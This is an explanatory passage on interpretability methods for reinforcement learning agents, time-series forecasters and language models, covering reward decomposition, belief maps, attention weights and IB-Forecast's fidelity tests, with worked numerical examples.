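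### Splitting the return by kind of reward

Many reward functions are sums. In Lunar Lander, the reward includes a bonus for landing safely, a penalty for crashing and a cost for fuel, but a standard agent receives only the total. In reward decomposition, the agent receives each kind of reward separately. Let r₀(c) be the part of the next reward that belongs to type c, so that r₀ is the sum of r₀(c) over all types, and likewise for later rewards. The return then splits in three steps:

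1. By definition, Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where E is the expected value if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.
2. Replacing each reward with the sum of its types and grouping the terms by type gives Q(s, a) = E[Σ_c (r₀(c) + γr₁(c) + γ²r₂(c) + …)].
3. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on each other. So Q(s, a) = Σ_c E[r₀(c) + γr₁(c) + γ²r₂(c) + …] = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

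Q_c(s, a) is the expected return from rewards of type c alone. The result is exact if every Q_c uses the same policy and discount factor.

Take a delivery robot that can cross a busy car park or go the long way round. With invented numbers, its estimates might be:

| | Delivery | Energy | Collisions | Total Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 8.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
| Across the car park | 9.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 | 4.0 |
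| Difference | −1.0 | −1.5 | +3.5 | +1.0 |

The robot takes the long route, even though this uses more energy and delays the delivery reward, which is therefore discounted more. It does so only because it expects a much smaller collision penalty on that route. The robot chooses by adding up these expected rewards and penalties, so they pass the test of causal necessity. If the expected collision penalty on the long route rose by more than 1, the robot would cross the car park instead.

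In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed this use of the method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. They call the bottom row of the table a reward difference explanation. The row is hard to read when there are many reward types, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the types that determine the choice. Suppose the robot has seven reward types, and the differences in favour of the long route are +5, +3, +1, +0.5, −4, −2 and −0.5.

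1. Add up the disadvantages, which gives 6.5.
2. Take the advantages from the largest down until they exceed that total. Here 5 + 3 = 8 is enough, so these two are the critical advantages.
3. Remove the smaller of the two, which leaves 5. Then take the disadvantages from the largest down until they exceed 5. Here 4 + 2 = 6 is enough, so these two are the critical disadvantages.

The two critical advantages are enough to justify the choice whatever the remaining advantages are, and the critical disadvantages show why both advantages are needed. A reader considers four numbers instead of seven. If one action is better in every respect, both sets are empty.

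Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this on a Lunar Lander agent with eight reward types, including shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as a penalty for high speed. In a state near the landing pad, avoiding a crash should have been the main reason for the agent's choice. But the minimal explanation for firing the main engine contained only the shaping rewards for speed and for distance from the pad, and the same pattern held for most other decisions. The agent landed well, but designers who care about crashes would want to know that the crash penalty had almost no influence on its choices.

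### Why all the parts must assume the same policy

An obvious way to learn the parts is to train each one as if its own reward were the only one that mattered. HRA, a method first used to speed up learning, does this. Each part then estimates how much of its reward the agent could earn if that part alone chose every action from the next step on. These estimates may assume different futures, so their sum may describe a future that can't happen.

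Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) give a small example in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. An agent stands between two rewards. It can take the left one or the right one, either of which ends the episode, or it can stay where it is and earn nothing for now. If each reward is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, separate training gives these values:

| Action | Left reward | Right reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
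| Go left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Staying looks best because the first part assumes the agent will go left next and the second assumes it will go right. The values are the same at the next step, so the agent keeps staying and never collects either reward. If both parts assume the agent will go left next, staying is worth 9 + 0 = 9, and the agent moves.

The remedy is a change in the update rule. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives r(c) and arrives in state s′. HRA moves Q_c(s, a) towards

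r(c) + γ max_a′ Q_c(s′, a′),

which uses the best next action for type c. Juozapaitis and colleagues move it towards

r(c) + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺),

where a⁺ is the next action with the highest total over all types. They prove that, if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state, each part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. Laroche and colleagues add that convergence is no longer guaranteed in general when each part sees only its own share of the state.

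Juozapaitis and colleagues also observed the fault in a trained agent. In a grid world with cliffs, gold bars and treasure, their HRA agent walked to the cell directly below the treasure and then pushed against a wall until time ran out. It didn't take the treasure because doing so ends the episode, while its estimates for every other action included rewards from both the gold and the treasure. An agent trained with the shared policy took the treasure, and its estimates were close to the exactly computed values.

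Even when all the parts of an agent evaluate the same policy, their estimates can mislead if the agent follows a different policy after training. In an earlier solution, *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), Russell and Zimdars had each part learn by Sarsa, a method that evaluates the actions the agent actually takes during training. This makes the parts consistent, but some of those actions are random exploratory ones that the agent stops taking once training ends. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues encountered this problem in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), where they trained an agent this way for a simple strategy game and showed its estimates to people. The trained agent never seemed to attack friendly units unless it had no other option. Yet even when it was about to attack an enemy, it often expected large penalties for damaging friendly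 units, because its estimates still allowed for random attacks that it would no longer make.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe reward decomposition as faithful to the agent's decision model, and they train their driving and Pacman agents with HRA. The description is right in that the agents choose actions by adding up the displayed numbers. But with HRA those numbers can be badly wrong as forecasts of the rewards the agent will later earn, and a person who sees a bar labelled "speeding up" will probably read it as a forecast.

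### Predicting named outcomes instead of rewards

Rewards are not always informative. A cart-pole agent gets one point for every step, so there is nothing to split. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) address this in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*. People name some outcomes that matter, such as how long the cart will remain in a safe part of the track. One network predicts these outcomes for each action, and a second network turns the predictions into Q:

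Q(s, a) = C(predicted outcomes of a in s)

Here C is the second network. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the outcomes are the reward types and C adds them up. C's only input is the predicted outcomes, so these outcomes form a concept bottleneck whose concepts describe the future instead of the present.

Since C needn't be a simple sum, subtraction no longer splits the difference in Q between two actions into a contribution from each outcome. Lin and colleagues instead move in small steps from the predicted outcomes of the rejected action to those of the chosen one, measuring at each step how sensitive C is to each outcome. An outcome's contribution is C's average sensitivity to it multiplied by the change in that outcome. The contributions add up to the difference in Q, apart from small errors from using finite steps, so minimal sufficient explanations still work.

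In one cart-pole state, the agent pushed left when the cart was near the right end of the track. The explanation rested mainly on the cart's position, as it should. Lin and colleagues then gave the agent the mirror image of that state, with the cart near the left end. The agent pushed left again, towards the edge, and the explanation now rested on the angle of the pole. They concluded that the agent had not learned how important the left boundary was, probably because it had rarely been there in training.

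They found a similar fault in a two-player strategy game. The agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent because it saved its resources for an attack in the top lane while the enemy destroyed its base in the bottom lane. Its predictions showed that it expected the rejected action to defend the base but gave more weight to the damage it expected to do in the top lane.

These predictions did not reduce performance. On cart-pole and Lunar Lander, the agents did as well as standard networks. In the strategy game, an agent with 17 named outcomes won nearly every game against its training opponent.

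### Which states does the agent expect to visit?

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) split the return by future state in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* Their agent learns a "belief map" alongside its Q-values. For each state s and action a, the map H(s, a) gives the number of times the agent expects to reach each later state-action pair, discounted like rewards. The agent updates the map whenever it updates Q, using the same rule but adding 1 to the entry for the current state and action where Q adds a reward.

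The map should then account for the Q-value. Yau and colleagues call a map consistent if

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[s′, a′] × R(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state s′ and an action a′. If the agent expects 0.9 visits to a pair that pays 10, 0.5 visits to one that costs 2, and no other rewards, Q must be 9 − 1 = 8. They prove that this holds throughout training if the agent uses tables, both tables start at zero, and the reward depends only on the current state and action. The condition alone would not identify the right map, because visits that earn nothing can take any value without affecting the sum. The stronger reason to trust the map is that it comes from the same experience as Q, by the same updates.

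Yau and colleagues also argue that nobody can recover such expectations afterwards from Q-values. Their example is a short journey with no discounting:

1. From the start, the agent goes to an upper or a lower state and earns nothing yet.
2. In each of these states, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1, and the journey ends.
3. The best return is 2 by either route, so the value of the start is 2.

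An agent that plans to go up and an agent that plans to go down both assign the start a value of 2, so the value doesn't show which way an agent plans to go. In general, many different futures can add up to the same Q.

Yau and colleagues conclude that no post-hoc method can produce explanations of this kind. That seems too strong if the question is where the agent will go, since an observer who can run the agent may be able to watch it. Their argument better suits the question of which futures the agent's estimates came from, which can differ from where the agent will actually go. They trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the risk of going over 21 if it took another card, which explained why it stopped too early. Simulating future games would have used the true odds and hidden the mistake.

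The agent still chooses its actions using Q, so editing the belief map would not change them. The map is also practical only for small problems. For cart-pole, Yau and colleagues divided the possible states into 162 cells. With two actions, the maps for a single state contain 648 numbers. The maps' guarantee no longer holds when neural networks replace the tables, because networks start from random weights instead of zeros.

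### When does the agent expect its rewards?

Two actions can have similar Q-values although their rewards arrive at very different times. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ at 0.95, the discounted rewards are:

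| Direction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes give 4 points before discounting, and the drone prefers the coins because most of them come sooner. Towers and colleagues build this table into the agent. Its network outputs the expected reward for each of the next N steps, plus one number for all later rewards, and the agent chooses the action with the highest sum. These outputs add up to Q by the same argument as for reward types, with rewards grouped by time step instead.

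The researchers retrained existing Atari agents in this form. With 25 time steps, the new agents scored 399 on Breakout (387 for the original), 1,444 on Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 on Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). In one Space Invaders state, the agent predicted rewards about every eight or nine steps, with sharp peaks for the first two and blurred ones later, as its estimates became less certain. In a Seaquest state, firing and waiting differed only in when the agent expected the next reward, so the choice hardly mattered in the long run.

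In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) leave the agent unchanged and train separate predictors to estimate the probability of named events at each future step. One agent drives a taxi that can run out of fuel or get stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, it would most likely pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would usually refuel first and not reach the passenger until about step 18. A reader can see both the plan and the fuel level at which it changes. Multiplying each event's probability by its reward also splits the return by both time step and type of reward.

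This is post-hoc explanation, but it doesn't conflict with the argument about Q-values, because the predictors learn from new experience in the environment. Their accuracy has to be checked separately. The mean squared errors against exact values were below 0.001, but the largest single error in a probability averaged up to 0.28 for actions the agent would choose and up to 0.78 for actions it would not. Explanations of why the agent rejected an action depend on predictions for the second group.

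### Asking a world model what should have been different

Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and use it to practise without acting in the real environment. The same model can show what would have followed from a different action. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* that this often doesn't help a user who already knows what the agent should have done and wants to know why it did something else. They add a reverse world model, which works backwards:

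1. The user names the action that the agent should have taken.
2. The ordinary world model predicts the state to which that action would have led.
3. The reverse model takes this state and the action and generates a picture of the state that should have come before.
4. The user compares the picture with the actual scene.

Tests of the method, including some with human participants, used agents that make coffee from odd ingredients in a simulated world. If someone has moved an object that the recipe needs, the picture may show it in its old place. This helps users who can't retrain the agent, because they can put the object back.

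The reverse model learns from the agent's own experience, played in reverse order, so it reconstructs situations like those in which the agent took the action during training. Its training does not test whether the policy would choose that action in the generated scene. The reverse model also has no part in choosing actions, so its pictures are post-hoc explanations. Singh and colleagues trained each agent on a single fixed layout to make it brittle, so there was one familiar scene to reconstruct. An agent trained in many kitchens might have many suitable earlier states, and the model may be unreliable for scenes far from its training data.

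Predicting further ahead is even harder. Ruggeri and colleagues object that small errors in a world model accumulate when it predicts one step after another, and that a few simulated futures cover only a fraction of what might happen. They therefore predict each future step directly.

### Who chooses the parts, and what lies behind them?

Reward decomposition is arithmetically valid for any division of the reward, including an unhelpful one. If the delivery robot's designers had combined energy and collisions into one type called "penalties", the long route would have an advantage of 2 in penalties, and nobody could tell that the robot was avoiding collisions. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads the code of the reward function, identifies meaningful components and rewrites the code to report each one separately. Someone still has to check that the components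 are the ones a user needs.

The estimates can also be wrong in ways that don't show in the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that their HRA agent for Lunar Lander predicted large positive returns from rewards that could only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. They traced this to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. It had produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. Splitting the return made the error visible because penalties can't add up to a positive number, but a wrong estimate with the right sign would be much harder to notice.

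Each part of the expected return usually comes from a neural network as well. Anderson and colleagues' agent used a separate network for each of six reward types, and each network read seven image layers of 40 by 40 pixels. A person can see how much damage the agent expects but not which features of the map led to that estimate. In Pong, the natural reward types are points won and points lost. An agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle could expect the same points from moving up, so splitting their returns would not reveal which had learned the wrong cue.

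## Do readable forecasting models show what their forecasts rest on?

A forecaster predicts future values from a stretch of past measurements, called the look-back window. It chooses no actions, so users don't need to ask what it is trying to achieve, but they may want a forecast explained. Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, give a typical question: "Why is the forecast of productivity at 15:00 so low?" The answer might describe the shape of the forecast, such as a daily dip in the afternoon, or the evidence behind it, such as a machine failure that morning. Readable forecasters differ in which of these they show.

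### Splitting a forecast into parts

Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, built a neural network whose forecast is the sum of a trend and a seasonal pattern:

trend(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t²

season(t) = b₁ cos(2πt) + c₁ sin(2πt) + b₂ cos(4πt) + c₂ sin(4πt) + …

Here t runs from 0 at the start of the forecast to almost 1 at its end. In a 24-hour forecast of electricity demand, for example, a₀ might be 100, a₁ 6, b₁ 10 and the other coefficients zero. Halfway through, the trend would be 103 and the season −10, so the forecast would be 93. The network computes the trend first and removes it from the look-back window before computing the season.

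This structure reduces accuracy only slightly. On a collection of 100,000 series, the readable version and an unrestricted one both had an average percentage error of 11.17. On tourism data, the readable version's error was 18.97 and the unrestricted version's was 18.47. But each of these forecasts is the median of the forecasts from 180 networks, and the median trend and median seasonal parts may not add up to the median forecast. A later version, described in *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021), adds a third part for outside variables and reduces errors on electricity prices by nearly 20%.

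The named parts of the forecast describe its shape but don't show the evidence for it. Opaque layers set the coefficients, so a reader can see that the model predicts demand will rise by 6 but not which past hours led to that estimate. The names are also imprecise. Each wave in the seasonal part completes a whole number of cycles over the forecast, so an 18-month forecast has no wave with a period of exactly 12 months.

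*PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) splits a forecast into contributions from segments of its input, such as one day of prices. The network encodes each segment separately, then weights the segments with a single attention layer. Every later step is linear, so the forecast is a sum with one term per segment. In an example from the Belgian electricity market, the largest terms came from the previous day's prices and from the demand and generation expected on the day being forecast.

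The terms add up exactly to the forecast, but they depend on each other. Because attention weights always add up to 1, changing one segment also changes the weights of the others. A term therefore gives a segment's contribution to this forecast, which may differ from how much the forecast would change without that segment.

### Comparing a sequence with stored cases

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents ProSeNet, a model that classifies a sequence by comparing it with prototypes. The prototypes are real sequences from the training data, sometimes shortened to their important events. A recurrent network turns the sequence into a list of numbers. For each prototype, ProSeNet computes the similarity e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the sequence's list and the prototype's, and multiplies it by a learned weight.

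ProSeNet classified the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" as negative. The most similar prototype, "good food but worst service", had a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1 towards "negative", so it added about 1.45 to the score for "negative". A prototype about slow service added another 0.33.

Ming and colleagues also used ProSeNet to predict which faults a car will develop. For one car with a recurring pair of fault codes, it estimated a 17% risk of a fuel-system fault that the car had never had. All three prototypes it displayed pointed to that fault, so a mechanic could compare the car with earlier cases. Overall, ProSeNet's predictions were about as good as those of an ordinary recurrent network.

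As with prototype policies, the reader sees how similar two cases are but not in what respect. People's judgments of similarity also don't always match the network's. Ming and colleagues showed participants a review and three prototypes and asked which prototype was closest in sentiment. Among reviews for which most people didn't choose "none of the above", the most popular answer matched the network's choice 62% of the time. Individual participants agreed with the most popular answer 67% of the time.

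### Weights on variables and moments

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a forecaster for data with many kinds of input, such as a shop's past sales, its location and the dates of coming holidays. TFT exposes variable weights, which set how much each input counts at each time step, and attention weights, which set how much each moment in the window counts towards each future step. In standard attention, several parallel units called heads each transform the data differently, which makes their weights hard to combine. The heads in TFT share one transformation, so a reader can look at the average of their weights.

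In Lim and colleagues' model of grocery sales, national holidays had the largest typical weight among inputs known in advance, at 0.22, followed by promotions at 0.17. Attention peaked at one-day intervals in the electricity and road traffic data, and its pattern in the stock-market volatility data changed during the 2008 financial crisis. Lim and colleagues also reported smaller errors than every other method they tested.

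Kreuzer and colleagues point out that a variable's weight doesn't show whether the variable raised or lowered the forecast. A low weight also doesn't prove that the information is unimportant. In the grocery data, the past day of the week had a weight below 0.01, yet the model's attention peaked weekly, so the model may have learned the weekly pattern from the sales figures themselves.

Another problem is that a recurrent network processes the series before the attention layer, so the attention weight on Tuesday applies to a summary that may include Monday. Some information also bypasses the attention layer through a side channel.

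### The dispute over attention

Two 2019 papers about text classifiers disagreed over whether attention weights explain a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly tested models in which a recurrent network processes a text in both directions and an attention layer then weights the words.

They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output is to the word, and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They used a correlation that is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had a correlation of about 0.37 with sensitivity and 0.30 with deletion. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation with sensitivity was only about 0.1.

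Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to "waste", but they found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction practically unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

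Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substituted weights. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights, but Jain and Wallace chose the substitutes separately for each text, so no actual model produces them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

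Wiegreffe and Pinter found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. With equal weights on all words, the score for telling hockey posts from baseball posts fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so it isn't surprising that changing the weights made little difference there. They then trained complete models that made the same predictions with different attention, but this attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's substituted weights had.

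Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simpler model that processes every word without its neighbours. If the alternative weights were equally good explanations, they should have helped this model just as much. Higher scores are better:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
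| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights were clearly better than the alternative on three of the four tasks, so they aren't arbitrary. This shows that they pick out words that are useful for the task, even to another model. But faithfulness requires evidence of how the original model used those words, which this result doesn't provide.

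Jain and Wallace's results suggest why attention can mislead. In their recurrent model, the weight on "waste" applies to a summary of the surrounding text, much as TFT's weight on Tuesday applies to a summary of nearby days. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation between attention weights and sensitivity on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

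*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes that researchers use saliency methods to find out which words mattered, since those methods exist for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judges the debate unlikely to end soon.

### Forecasting from a few open segments

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, limit which data the model can use. Their system, IB-Forecast, works in five steps:

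1. For each variable, it subtracts the mean of the look-back window and divides by the standard deviation. This removes the level and scale.
2. It subtracts a learned seasonal profile, such as the typical shape of a day. What remains is how far each measurement departs from the usual pattern.
3. It cuts these deviations into segments of 12 time steps. A gate network scores every segment and opens or closes a gate on each.
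4. It sets the deviations in closed segments to zero, and a second network, the readout, predicts future deviations from what is left.
5. It adds the seasonal profile for the future hours, multiplies by the standard deviation and adds the mean.

Suppose electricity demand has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the profile for 6 p.m. is 0.8. The expected demand at 6 p.m. is 50 + 10 × 0.8 = 58. If the actual demand was 63, the deviation is 0.5. Closing the gate on that segment replaces 0.5 with zero, as if demand had been 58. If the readout predicts a deviation of 0.3 for a future hour whose profile is 0.6, the forecast is 50 + 10 × 0.9 = 59.

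IB-Forecast's training penalises forecasting errors and any departure from a budget, such as 20% of gates open. The gates are strictly open or closed, so training uses a straight-through operator, as the tree method SYMPOL does. In one example with seven variables and 96 hours of history, IB-Forecast opened the gates for about nine of 56 segments. Across many windows from the same data, it tended to select the most recent segments and those from about four days earlier.

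### Testing an explanation by deleting data

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the forecasts depend on the data that each explanation selects. They used two measures, both relative to how far the forecast moves when all the data are deleted:

comprehensiveness = shift after deleting the selected data / shift after deleting everything

sufficiency = shift after keeping only the selected data / shift after deleting everything

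A good selection has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. The fidelity score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. If deleting everything moves the forecast by 10 units, deleting only the selection moves it by 9, and keeping only the selection moves it by 1, then comprehensiveness is 0.9, sufficiency is 0.1, and the fidelity score is 0.8.

Every method had to select the same amount of data as IB-Forecast's open gates selected, which was 14% to 20% on average. ETTh1 and ETTm1 contain hourly and 15-minute records from electricity transformers, and Weather contains 21 measurements from a German weather station. DLinear is a simple forecaster that predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past values.

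| Explanation | Model it explains | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's gates | IB-Forecast | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| DLinear's weights | DLinear | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| PatchDecomp's contributions | PatchDecomp | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| TFT's weights | TFT | −1.48 | −0.35 | 0.42 |
| Occlusion | IB-Forecast | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| TIMING | IB-Forecast | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
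| Integrated Gradients | IB-Forecast | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Dynamask | IB-Forecast | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| ExtremalMask | IB-Forecast | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Random selection | IB-Forecast | −0.68 | −0.55 | −0.59 |

Occlusion, TIMING, Integrated Gradients, Dynamask and ExtremalMask are post-hoc methods. Occlusion replaces one segment of the input at a time and records how much the forecast changes. TIMING and Integrated Gradients add up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Dynamask and ExtremalMask search for a good selection of inputs separately for each forecast. IB-Forecast's gates scored higher than all of these methods, and higher than a simple gradient-based saliency method, on all three datasets.

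DLinear scores low on the transformer data even though its weights show exactly how it computes each forecast. Suppose a forecast is the sum of ten inputs that contribute one unit each, and an explanation may select only two of them. Deleting those two removes two of the ten units, and keeping only those two removes eight. The score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, even though the attribution is correct. The fidelity score therefore measures how concentrated a model's evidence is, as well as whether the explanation is true. Zheng and colleagues give this reason for DLinear's results, but their conclusion that existing readable forecasters have unfaithful explanations doesn't follow for DLinear.

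The same effect may explain part of PatchDecomp's low scores. TFT's result on ETTh1 is harder to explain this way, because keeping only the inputs with the highest weights moved its forecast more than twice as far as deleting all the inputs did.

PatchDecomp had done better than TFT in an earlier deletion test by Tomioka and Yoshimura, who replaced the most important 5% to 15% of the inputs with each variable's average and measured how far the forecasts moved. On five electricity markets, PatchDecomp's forecasts moved further than TFT's, and further than they did when random segments were deleted. In Zheng and colleagues' test, TFT had the higher comprehensiveness on ETTh1 (0.80 against 0.19) and ETTm1 (0.57 against 0.30). The two tests used different data and calculations. Tomioka and Yoshimura did not divide by the effect of deleting all the inputs, so a model that reacts strongly to any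 missing data would do well in their test.

### Does the test favour IB-Forecast?

Zheng and colleagues replace each deleted measurement with its expected seasonal value, which they argue keeps the altered data realistic. But IB-Forecast treats closed segments the same way, so this method nearly guarantees it a high score. If its gates didn't change when the data was altered, keeping only the open segments would give the readout the same input as before, so sufficiency would be 0. Deleting the open segments would give the readout only zeros, so comprehensiveness would be 1. The score would then be a perfect 1 whichever segments the gates had selected. The actual scores are a little lower, presumably because the gate network runs again on the altered data and opens different gates.

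The high score therefore mainly confirms that the readout uses only the open segments, which was already clear from the design. The score is more informative about the post-hoc methods, which had to find those segments. For models without a seasonal profile, the replacement was the window's mean. The resulting flat stretch in the middle of an hourly series may be unlike anything in TFT's training data, and TFT's forecast could change for that reason alone.

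Closed segments can also affect the forecast in a way the test doesn't measure, because IB-Forecast computes the level and scale from the whole window. Suppose 12 of 96 hourly readings lie in a closed segment and each rises by 8 units. The mean rises by 1 unit, which by itself raises every value in the forecast by 1. The gates would not show this. Zheng and colleagues hold the level and scale fixed during the test and claim faithfulness only under that condition, but a user who reads just the gates could easily overlook it.

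Closed segments can also affect the forecast through the gate network, which processes every segment before selecting which to open. A closed segment's contents can change which other segments the readout receives, and the pattern of open gates can itself carry information. The readout forecasts each variable from that variable's own history, so when the gate network compares several variables, one variable can influence another's forecast only through the gates. A reader would see which segments were open but not that another variable had caused them to open. The gates also don't show how the readout turns the open segments into a forecast.

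### Data with known causes

In a second test, which involved no deletion, Zheng and colleagues generated artificial series in which they knew which moments affected the future. They measured how often each explanation ranked a relevant moment above an irrelevant one. Random ranking would score 0.5. When the cause was a short pulse, IB-Forecast scored 0.91, PatchDecomp 0.90 and TFT 0.55. This supports the doubts about TFT's weights and suggests that PatchDecomp's contributions are much better than its fidelity scores imply.

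In a harder version, the series also contained a noisy copy of the pulse that helped predict the future but did not cause it. IB-Forecast scored 0.88 and PatchDecomp 0.82, but IB-Forecast's result depended on the strength of the penalty that discourages open gates. At a strength of 0.1, it mostly made little use of the copy. At 0.02, its score fell to between 0.09 and 0.36 because it relied more on the copy than on the real cause. Since 0.02 was the default strength for real data, its gates there may show what the forecast used without showing what caused the outcome.

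The artificial data also follow IB-Forecast's assumptions, with a level, a scale, a repeating cycle and a few important deviations. Even so, PatchDecomp's forecasting error was about half of IB-Forecast's on the version with a simple pulse.

### Forecasting errors

On real data, IB-Forecast was about as accurate as the best opaque models. The table shows mean squared errors averaged over forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, where lower is better. The last column also includes two more sets of transformer data.

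| Model | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather | Five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast | 0.438 | 0.383 | 0.244 | 0.344 |
| PatchDecomp | 0.456 | 0.384 | 0.253 | 0.358 |
| DLinear | 0.456 | 0.403 | 0.265 | 0.407 |
| TFT | 0.581 | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.420 |
| TQNet (opaque) | 0.441 | 0.377 | 0.242 | 0.343 |
| CycleNet (opaque) | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.243 | 0.347 |
| PatchTST (opaque) | 0.469 | 0.387 | 0.259 | 0.356 |

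These errors may not come from the same trained models as the fidelity scores. Zheng and colleagues say they used the 20% budget to study explanations and a milder penalty elsewhere. When they varied the budget directly, error still rose only slightly. Forecasting from 13% to 20% of the data in the window raised the squared error by at most 3.5% and the absolute error by up to about 6%, compared with using all of it.

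Much of the accuracy comes from the seasonal profile, which a reader can plot as a typical day. Removing the profile raised the squared error on ETTh1 by about 10%. Removing the budget left every gate open and lowered the error by only 2%. The fidelity score was then a perfect 1, even though the explanation no longer excluded anything, so the score means little without the share of open gates.

IB-Forecast's accuracy fell further behind TQNet's on road traffic data from 862 sensors, where its squared error was 9% higher on average. Doubling the width or depth of the gate network barely changed that error. On two other large datasets, covering electricity use and solar power, the gap was 2% to 3%.

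## Can a language model be built so that its predictions can be traced?

IB-Forecast chooses from a few dozen segments of data, while a language model may use thousands of earlier words and billions of weights to choose among some 100,000 possible next words. But the language model's last step is a short calculation, and several interpretable designs start with that step.

### How a word gets its score

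Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model's layers produce a hidden vector h, a list of several thousand numbers that sums up the context. The model also stores an equally long list of weights, W_y, for every token y it can produce. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

score(y) = h · W_y

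Like NUDGE, it then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total to get probabilities.

The entries of h have no names, so this arithmetic explains nothing by itself. But suppose that h is a sum of vectors that stand for concepts, plus a residual r for whatever the concepts leave out:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + r

Here v₁ is the first concept's vector, and a₁ is its activation, which measures how strongly the concept is present. Multiplying everything by W_y gives

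score(y) = a₁(v₁ · W_y) + a₂(v₂ · W_y) + … + r · W_y

Each concept now has its own share of the score, and the shares add up exactly to that score, as the parts of a return do in reward decomposition.

This example uses the text "She returned the book to the", two possible next words and invented numbers. The unknown concept is one the model learned that has no name.

| Part of h | Activation | Share of score for "library" | Share of score for "shop" |
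|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept: library services | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.60 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Known concept: retail shopping | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.2 × 5.0 = 1.00 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60 |
| Residual | – | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Total | | 4.50 | 2.80 |

The score for "library" is 1.7 points higher than the score for "shop", which makes "library" about 5.5 times as likely. If the activation of "library services" is set to zero and nothing else is changed, the scores become 0.90 for "library" and 2.35 for "shop", which makes "shop" about 4.3 times as likely.

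The shares would still add up exactly if the concept vectors were random, because the residual makes up any difference. A reader therefore also needs to know whether the concept vectors represent what their names suggest, and how much of the score comes from the residual.

### Inside Steerling-8B

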